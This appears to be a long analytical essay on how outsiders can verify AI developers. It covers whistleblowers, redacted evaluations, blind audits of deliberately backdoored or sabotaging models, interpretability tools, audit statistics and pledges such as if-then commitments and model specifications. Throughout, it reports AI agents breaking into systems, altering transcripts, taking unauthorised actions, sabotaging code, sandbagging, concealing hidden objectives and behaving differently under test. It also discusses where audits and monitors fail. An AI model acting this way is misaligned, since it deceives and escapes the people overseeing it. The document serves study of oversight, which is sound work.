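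Independent evaluators can also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He thinks the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic, since large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

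His point is clearest for rare events. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs for break-ins. If three of those runs contained one, an evaluator who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Evaluators therefore need automated searches of the whole record, or employees who will tell them where to look. This makes the limits on whom Apollo can talk to more serious than they may appear.

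### Whistleblowers

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that if Anthropic were using its announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone at the company would blow the whistle. How likely this is depends on how many people know. Suppose each employee who knew of a deception had a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would report it would be 78 per cent if 50 people knew, but only 14 per cent if five did. A secret training run would involve many engineers, while perhaps only a few executives would know the real reason for a delay, so whistleblowers are a better check on what a company does than on why it does it.

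Even well-placed insiders usually speak only after they have left. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, then resigned and warned that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him calling such resignations "something of a cliché". The public learns something from a warning like his, but the company loses an employee who could have kept watching, and those who stay have to weigh speaking up against their careers.

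Employees who own company shares may also lose money by reporting misconduct. An employee with $5 million in shares who expects a report to halve their value would expect to lose $2.5 million, which legal protection against dismissal would not cover. If there were an even chance that the authorities would act on the report and pay a reward, the reward would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh that loss on average.

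Brundage proposes a worldwide system of bounties to address this problem, modelled on the payments that the US Securities and Exchange Commission makes to people who report financial fraud. Someone might earn a bounty by revealing a secret data centre built with black-market chips, or by reporting a company that deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. Ideally the authorities would pay few bounties, because the prospect of exposure would deter developers from attempting the deception.

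He also names several ways such a system could go wrong. People might leak trade secrets or dangerous technology along with their evidence. Some might spread false accusations, or arrange misconduct in order to report it, and anyone who informed on a military project could be in serious danger. A bounty office would therefore need secure ways to receive evidence and people able to test it. Evaluators inside a company could do some of the testing, but an employee is less likely to approach them if the evaluators have to inform the employer first.

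### Openness and secrets

Some of what an overseer would like to publish is dangerous or commercially valuable. The sharpest dispute so far concerns METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

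This is a serious argument, and a benign developer could well make it. But an opportunist would make it too, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions. The redactions also meant that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal. In a summary that appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

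METR's earlier study of four companies caused less difficulty. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing redacted was important to METR's conclusions. For the November investigation, METR had what it called unprecedented access to data about Anthropic's research. Evaluators who see more of a company's secrets can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may be able to show the public a smaller share of their reasons.

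Brundage suggests several ways to ease the conflict. A neutral auditor can confirm a claim without releasing all the evidence, much as inspectors of chemical factories check for weapons production while protecting the owners' intellectual property. A law can require every company to disclose the same information, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. Rivals can also exchange information a little at a time, each waiting for the other to reciprocate before sharing more.

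Evaluators have added their own safeguard, the right to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. It helps readers judge how far a report rests on evidence they can't see, but they still can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. Somebody else has to read the full version to check that. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the foundation is part of OpenAI's own structure, and a government agency or a second evaluator would have less reason to protect the company.

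Secrecy is a much weaker objection to checking Anthropic's training delay. The company treats information about computing power and training as commercially secret, but an evaluator would have to publish only three facts: that Anthropic had planned to start training in November, that it could have done so, and that it did not start before January. Anthropic has already announced the months. METR's staff have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October, so they are well placed to confirm all three facts. If no evaluator has publicly confirmed them a few months after training begins, outsiders should give the delay little more credit than an announcement anyone could have made.

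## Whether a model's dispositions can be read well enough to vouch for it

A developer can be honest, careful and open to inspection and still be unable to vouch for its own model, because no record shows what a trained model will do in a situation it has never encountered. By contrast, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm a training delay from a schedule and records of chip use.

### What training selects for

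Training rewards a model only for what it does in the cases its developer includes. Suppose a company trains a coding model on 10,000 problems and rewards it whenever its program passes automatic tests. A model that tries to write correct programs would score well. If the tests were thorough, a model that writes whatever will pass them would score just as well. A model that writes correct programs for everyone except one customer who never appears in training would too. These models would behave differently only on problems left out of training, such as one with faulty tests.

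The company can add problems with faulty tests, but different dispositions will still produce the same behavior on every case in the larger set and different behavior elsewhere. Good intentions affect which tasks the company includes and what it rewards, but they can't determine which of two dispositions with the same score the model ends up with. Neither can a model specification, which describes the disposition the company wants.

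Little of a model's record carries over to its successor, either. A company's record builds up because many of the same people and procedures stay from year to year, whereas a new model may differ from the last in size, data and rewards all at once. Patell and Guest feared a type shift when a government changes, and the shift can be even more complete when one model replaces another.

An earlier model's record is some evidence about its successor, because the same team usually trains both with similar methods. Faults do recur. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins that summer partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both faults in its reports on earlier models. Good behaviour is less certain to recur, since a more capable model has options that its predecessor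 lacked. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### What behavioural tests can show

The most direct evidence of a model's disposition is what it does in tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used the same settings as Anthropic's usual pre-release audit, which produces about 2,100 test conversations from roughly 700 starting instructions. If a model behaved well in all 2,100, and they were a random sample of its future work, an overseer could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one case in 700. A model that handled a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 1,400 times a day.

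The sample isn't random, though, because testers have to guess which situations matter. Models can also act differently when they recognise a test, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. Even thousands of clean conversations can't rule out a bad disposition that one clear case of sabotage could reveal.

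### Blind audits for planted faults

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed a fault, and nobody knows which. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

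Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later version of the game, in which the auditor has to identify the one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. In earlier rounds, some tools for examining the model's internal workings had helped auditors win by leading them back to the training data that planted the motivation. There may be no such data for a disposition that nobody planted.

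Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to a real decision about whether to release a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits examined all five with the help of an automated auditing agent. He identified every one correctly within two hours, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent and the chance for each benign model below 50 per cent.

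Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This is encouraging evidence for the tests, but it weakens the case for automating them fully.

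However, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and there were only three of them. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs also looked much like the benign models on most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, so an auditor who never tested them on work resembling Anthropic's own might have passed them all.

In AuditBench, a much larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, among them flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess using two methods, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

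| What the investigating agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a tool that adjusts the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a helper that has the model complete many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group most resembles future frontier models.

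Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. The tool that adjusted models towards honesty led them to confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted effort on false leads. In another case, a tool detected internal activity related to the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue that the model faked solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

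These rates may understate how well today's audits work, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, working without human help. They may also overstate it, because a deliberately planted behaviour can leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually in training. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises a further doubt about research on planted faults, citing researchers who thought that their own test models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). If a detector doesn't flag such a model, the detector may not be at fault, because the model may not believe it is deceiving anyone.

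### When a competitor runs the tests

A competitor has little reason to overlook a fault in another company's model. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, four case studies of models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. If rivals publish cases like these, outsiders don't have to rely on each developer's account of its own products.

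But a competitor also gains by making another company's model look bad, and it can choose the cases that do so. A case study shows that a model can behave in a certain way, but gives much less evidence of how often it does. A rival's report that it found no problems would be more persuasive, because the rival would probably have preferred to find some.

Rivals usually have no more access to a model than any customer does. *AuditBench* mentions an earlier experiment in which auditors who could see only a model's outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) likewise found that such audits detected few planted loyalties, even when auditors knew whom the model served, while checks of the training data worked much better. But companies guard their training data closely, especially from competitors. Testing by rivals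 therefore works well against leniency but does little to solve the lack of access.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might avoid some of these problems, because it examines what a model computes as well as the text it produces. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into ordinary text. They use two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation, *h*, into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. If the reconstruction is *ĥ*, training reduces the average value of

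‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that their explanations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The explanations have led researchers to real faults. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

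Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the explanations describe. When the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers, and added it to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

An auditing agent with this tool won the game with the hidden motivation only 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data that planted the motivation. That was still a large improvement on agents without the tool, which won less than 3 per cent of the time even with other interpretability tools.

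The explanations can also be false. They sometimes refer to phrases that don't appear in the conversation, and researchers can catch these errors by checking the text. A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare it with, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

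Lie detectors are more precise in what they measure, but they may add little to asking the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested lie detection on eight models that falsely denied having goals planted in them. One method used a second model trained to answer questions about the tested model's activations, and another used a simple detector that reads the activations directly. With false alarms limited to 2 per cent of honest answers, the two methods detected a median of 43 and 40 per cent of the lies respectively, compared with 39 per cent for the models' self-reports.

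If the misses were independent, a model that told ten such lies would almost certainly set off at least one alarm. But a sound model that gave 100 honest answers would set off about two false alarms, so an auditor would have to look for an unusual number of them. This method would fail if the detector kept missing the same kind of lie.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding how models work. The interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the units it examined in one open model have a single main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the result important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even a complete list of what each part does wouldn't show how the parts combine in a situation nobody has tried.

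In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that it is moving away from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models. The team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

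The tools can therefore suggest what is wrong with a model, catch some misconduct and help explain an incident afterwards. They can't yet support a guarantee that a model has no bad disposition, and a company that would benefit from giving one admits this.

The need for such tools is growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Judging a model by reading its reasoning may therefore work less well on the next model than it did on the last.

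Investigators also need access to the right model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it could not question the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody examined the model's activations, so the investigators had to rely largely on the agents' own account of what they had done.

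### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden bad disposition. An audit passes 90 per cent of sound models and wrongly flags the rest. These numbers are illustrative. If the audit catches a share *c* of bad models, the chance that a model is bad after it passes is

0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + 0.9 × 0.9].

If the audit catches 75 per cent of bad models, a pass lowers the risk that a model is bad from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. If it catches only 25 per cent, a pass lowers the risk to 8.5 per cent. In the second case, most of the overseer's doubt remains, although the developer can truthfully announce that its model passed an independent audit.

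*AuditBench* did not measure the rates the formula needs. It measured how often the agent identified a particular fault, and an auditor might realise that something was wrong without identifying it. It also included no sound models, so it did not measure how often the agent would have accused one. If its identification rates were treated as catch rates, 58 per cent would give a remaining risk of 4.9 per cent, and 22.2 per cent would give 8.8 per cent. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers a developer should publish, because a report that a model passed means little unless readers know how often the same audit catches bad models and clears sound ones.

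Passing several audits is reassuring only if the audits tend to miss different models. In the table, which continues the example, each audit errs independently of the others in the columns for separate misses, while every audit gives the same result as the first in the columns for shared misses.

| Audits passed | Catches 75%, separate misses | Catches 75%, shared misses | Catches 25%, separate misses | Catches 25%, shared misses |
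|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% |

When the audits share a blind spot, the second and third add nothing, because they will miss any bad model that the first missed. Real audits probably fall between this case and full independence. Different organisations may use the same open-source tools, build their tests around the same known failures, and check their methods on the same planted faults. A developer with three certificates may have little more evidence than a developer with one.

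*AuditBench* shows how much a change of method can help. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts when it relied on conversation. It found the bias in 15 of 16 with the helper that completes text, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations. No tool was best at everything. Reports from Petri raised the agent's success at finding excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 attempts to 41, but lowered its success at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. An overseer who can pay for a second audit should therefore choose a different kind.

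After a failed audit, the developer will try to fix the model and test it again. If it trains the model on the cases the auditors found, it may remove the symptoms but leave the disposition. Passing the same test would then be weaker evidence than passing it on the first attempt.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers hope to rely less on audits by training models whose good behaviour extends to situations outside their training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) shows that they can improve what they can measure. The company had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy, and Claude found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic nevertheless calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded.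 According to the technical report, the team chose these failures partly because they already had benchmarks, which problems whose answers people can't reliably judge do not.

*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues in May 2026, provides better evidence that training can carry over. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test, however, improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

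The interpretability team was less optimistic in December. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over in some experiments, while Lindsey describes what often happens across the company's work. Together they suggest that a developer can't assume its training has worked more widely than its tests have shown. Outsiders can also ask whether any claimed improvement appeared on tests that the developer had not trained for.

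### Trust in a developer that doesn't fully understand its model

A developer might reply that it can deserve trust even if it can't vouch for its model, by admitting what it doesn't know and limiting what the model may do until it knows more. A reputation for candour and caution can work, unlike one for the model's disposition, because the developer chooses whether to be candid and cautious.

Anthropic has some claim to candour. In its August statement, it attributed the break-ins to poor operational security as well as to the models' own faults, announced plans for an independent review by METR, and discussed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. But critics can point to the company's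 letter to Congress, which blamed misconfiguration and was less candid than the August statement.

Candour makes a developer's figures more believable. If an overseer trusts a company's account of its audits, it can accept the company's estimate that the audits catch, say, 25 per cent of bad models. But a model that passes still has an 8.5 per cent chance of being bad, and the developer's honesty only makes it easier for others to know that risk.

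Restricting a model can reduce the harm that a bad disposition would do. Suppose that releasing a model without restrictions would bring benefits worth 1. If the chance of a bad disposition is 3 per cent, release is worthwhile on average when the harm it would do is less than 33. If the chance is 8.5 per cent, the limit is about 12. A developer can keep the possible harm below the limit by restricting what the model can reach, watching what it does, or keeping it away from sensitive work. In October, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their limited capabilities kept the possible harm small. As models improve, the same uncertainty about their dispositions should lead to tighter restrictions.

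Overseers can check much of this more easily than they can read a disposition. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that the system it now had for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. As Henry points out, that system wasn't running at the time. Running it would not have required anyone to understand the model. An overseer could require such monitoring and require developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident so that investigators can question it.

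Restrictions also need to cover a company's internal use of its models. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess the alignment of new models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successor less safe. In the list that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the framework lets Anthropic decide for itself how to restrict one of the most important uses of a model whose dispositions are uncertain.

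A developer can also be candid without being cautious. David Robinson, who later resigned, was the lead writer of the safety report on OpenAI's Astra model. Mowshowitz reads the report as an unmistakable warning that something was badly wrong. An overseer who gave OpenAI credit for publishing it would still need to ask what the company changed as a result.

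## Whether agreed principles make a breach easier to recognise

Evaluators who can read all of a developer's records may still disagree about whether it broke a commitment if nobody settled beforehand what the commitment required. That disagreement weakens a reputation. In the game between developer and overseer, a patient developer that lost all trust lost 99 units, which was enough to deter it from a lapse worth 60. Suppose instead that many customers and governments each hold an equal share of that trust, and only half of them regard the developer's action as a breach. The developer then loses about 50 units, which is too little to deter the lapse.

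A vague standard also has much the same effect as noisy evidence, because an observer who sees everything but often misjudges it is little better off than one who relies on unreliable reports.

### A principle for cases nobody foresaw

*Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990) argued that economists could not fully explain how firms behave without "a framework for dealing with the unforeseen". *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) summarises the theory using the example of a long-term job. No contract can list every task and emergency, so one party, usually the employer, decides what to do as events arise. The employee accepts this if they trust the employer to decide fairly, and the employer decides fairly to protect its reputation. But after an event neither foresaw, they may have no shared idea of what fair treatment would have been, in which case the employee can't tell whether to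 go on trusting the employer.

Kreps's solution is a principle that both sides can apply to new cases. In this theory, corporate culture is partly the principle and partly the way a firm communicates it, so that subordinates can monitor how their superiors apply it. An AI developer is in the employer's position because it decides how to handle risks that nobody has yet described, and other people have to live with the decision.

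An agreed principle is useful only if outsiders can tell afterwards whether the developer followed it. A developer therefore has a reason to choose a simple principle over a better one that only insiders could apply, and to follow it even when another decision would do more good. Suppose a developer has promised to publish every serious incident within a week, but it would be wiser to keep one quiet for a month. Outsiders who can't see the reason for the delay can't tell it from a cover-up, so the developer may do better to publish on time anyway.

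Itoh stresses that the reputation in Kreps's theory belongs to the firm, not to the people who run it, so even a manager who is about to leave has a reason to behave well. Suppose an owner could make $15 million in her last year by cheating customers, or $10 million by treating them fairly. If a buyer would pay over $5 million more for a firm with a good reputation, she makes more by treating customers fairly and then selling the firm. Executives with shares in an AI company have a similar incentive, as long as the reputation is worth more than they could gain by abusing it and buyers can tell whether it is still good.

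To recognise a breach, outsiders must know in advance what a developer's principle requires, be able to check afterwards whether the developer complied, and notice if the developer changes it.

### One event under two pledges

Suppose an AI agent inside a company uses an employee's payment details to rent computers from an outside supplier to finish a task sooner. An engineer notices two days later, blocks the payments and lets the agent carry on. The company tells nobody for three weeks. No one had imagined such an event when the company wrote its pledge.

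| | Vague pledge | Precise pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We will keep our AI under human control and respond responsibly when things go wrong." | "If a model uses an outside system that no employee has approved, we will suspend it within 24 hours of finding out and tell our outside evaluator within 72 hours." |
| What the company can say | An engineer caught the problem and fixed it | Very little, unless an employee approved the rental |
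| What critics can say | Two days unnoticed is a loss of control, and silence is irresponsible | The agent kept running, and the evaluator heard nothing for three weeks |
| Evidence that would decide the matter | None that both sides would accept | Approval records, the agent's logs and the date of the report |

The precise pledge covers the event without mentioning payment details or rented computers, because it describes a whole class of events by a feature that would appear in the company's logs. It also protects a careful company. If the company had suspended the agent and reported the incident on time, it could have proved that it kept its word, whereas under the vague pledge critics could still have accused it of breaking its word.

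If an employee had told the agent to "do whatever it takes", the company might still argue that this was approval, but the dispute would be about one instruction that an evaluator could read.

### When a firm rule is worth its cost

The precise pledge could also force the company into a bad decision. If the agent were defending the company's network against thieves, suspending it within 24 hours might let them in. A more flexible goal, such as limiting the harm from unapproved access, would allow the company to keep the agent running. But an opportunistic company could use that flexibility as an excuse not to suspend a model whenever doing so was inconvenient.

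Whether a firm rule or a flexible goal is better depends on how much outsiders trust the developer and how well they can check its excuses. Suppose a rule applies 100 times over several years, and following it does 5 units of harm in each of ten cases, or 50 in total. Under a flexible goal, a benign developer would make exceptions only in those ten cases. An opportunist would also make them in 30 others, each time doing the public 5 units of harm, or 150 in total. If both kinds of developer would obey a firm rule, the rule is better whenever the chance that the developer is an opportunist is above one in three.

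Now suppose evaluators can examine the developer's reasons and prevent 25 of the 30 unjustified exceptions. The public then loses at most 25 under the flexible goal, so it is better than the rule even if the developer is certainly an opportunist. These numbers are invented, but firm rules seem to suit developers whom outsiders distrust and can't inspect, and better inspection seems to make discretion safer. As a compromise, a developer could depart from a rule if it told its evaluator why before the deadline. An opportunist could still invent excuses, but it would have to put each one on record.

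Some experimental evidence suggests that the form of an agreement matters. In *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021), pairs of buyers and sellers played a trading game over several periods. The players knew that conditions would change but not how, and could first make a non-binding agreement about how to play. An earlier version of the study reports that, after the change, pairs who had stated general principles did better than pairs who had relied on specific rules.

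Agreements based on principles can still be clear, so their better results don't show that vagueness helps. In a trading game, "split any profit equally" gives a definite answer however costs change. "Pay $10 a unit" is just as definite but may make no sense once costs change, while "treat each other fairly" applies to every case but settles very little. The comparison doesn't prove that principles caused the better results, since players who cooperate well may simply prefer principles. Gibbons and colleagues conclude only that agreements based on principles may improve performance, and warn that good ones may be difficult to build. AI developers may find it even harder, because they usually write their principles without the people who will judge them.

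### If-then commitments

Anthropic's old promise to pause was an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky explains in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that, under such a commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if they aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

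People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon think the safeguards will soon apply, while those who think it may never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

The commitment is clear, but outsiders may struggle to check whether its "if" condition has been met. Nobody could responsibly run the ideal experiment, in which determined people without expertise would try to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without it. Testers can instead have people do laboratory work with harmless materials, but in 2024 they mostly used simple tests that were easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test probably can't do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic ran into this difficulty when its models began to pass these tests.

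A developer could avoid the ambiguity by tying its safeguards to the test result instead of the capability. If it promised to apply them to any model that answered 80 per cent of a fixed set of questions correctly, anyone with the scores could tell whether the promise applied. The drawback is that some harmless models would then carry expensive safeguards. The developer would also have to specify who runs the test and how hard they try to draw out the capability. Karnofsky notes that a model may show a capability only after better prompting, further training or access to more tools, so a developer could stay below the threshold by putting little effort into the test.

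The "then" part can be vague too. Under OpenAI's framework at the time of the primer, the company could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after applying safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework set capability levels but let the company choose suitable safeguards case by case, though it planned to match them to levels later. If OpenAI had released a model it rated "high" even with safeguards, an outsider could have shown that it broke its rule, whereas Google DeepMind could have defended almost any safeguards as suitable.

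The main weakness of voluntary if-then commitments is that the developer can amend them on its own, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise. A public archive of every version would prevent quiet changes. A fixed notice period would do more, because a developer that had to wait 90 days before loosening a rule couldn't drop it in the week that a model failed a test. Karnofsky also suggests that regulators could enforce such commitments, and the company could then no longer amend them alone.

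### Model specifications as promises

A model specification covers far more situations than an if-then commitment, and usually leaves more to judgement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mainly on explaining values, but also lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive, so that a user can't override the company's rules. OpenAI has published dated versions since 2024, which makes quiet changes easier to spot.

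A published specification helps outsiders to interpret misconduct. Suppose a chatbot steers users towards its developer's other products. If the specification forbids this, the behaviour is a fault for the developer to fix, and if the specification allows it, the developer chose it. Without a specification, the developer could call the behaviour a fault or a choice, whichever was convenient.

A model can break its specification without the developer having broken a promise, because the specification records what the developer intended and training may not have instilled it. A specification would be a better test of the developer if it came with promises about the developer's conduct. The developer could promise to use the published text in training, to give no customer a model trained on a secret alternative, and to withdraw any model that broke a rule more often than a stated rate. Evaluators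 could check the first two promises from training records without having to judge the model's disposition.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, contains both checkable and uncheckable rules. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's models must not escalate their own access, hide their actions from human auditors or keep working after their authorisation expires. Logs could show whether a model had broken these rules. The draft also requires models to weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing a legitimate request, in proportion to how likely and severe the harm would be. Two reasonable people could apply that rule to the same request and reach opposite answers.

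Microsoft plans tests that would make some of the code easier to check. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's first method breaks 15 basic behaviours into smaller traits that testers can score. One scenario examines whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. Microsoft acknowledges that some of the behaviours conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human well-being. It also asked the public where the code's language was "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. An opportunist would have little reason to invite such corrections, though asking for them takes almost no effort.

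Microsoft's draft rulebook requires a model to fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Such a firm requirement will sometimes lead to foolish results, but it removes the most tempting excuse for misconduct, that the model was only trying to finish its work.

Nobody can yet show that Microsoft has broken its AI code of conduct, because the company hasn't trained any models on it. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models now behave. Microsoft plans to publish a revised version by the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. Readers can then compare the two versions to see whether the company has loosened the rules that would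 burden it most.

Outsiders also can't hold every company to the same specification. Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and forbids its models to claim feelings, while Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A model's claim to have feelings would break Microsoft's code but might be consistent with Anthropic's constitution.

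### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has the advantage that all six companies accepted the same text, which calls for four layers of control. The wording in the table comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

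| Layer | What outsiders could confirm | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" over models' capabilities and alignment | That the company has written controls | How strict they must be |
| An internal team that checks the controls | That the team exists | Its size and powers |
| An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Who the auditor is | What counts as independent, and what the auditor may see |
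| An independent committee of the board | Who its members are | How quickly the company must fix problems |

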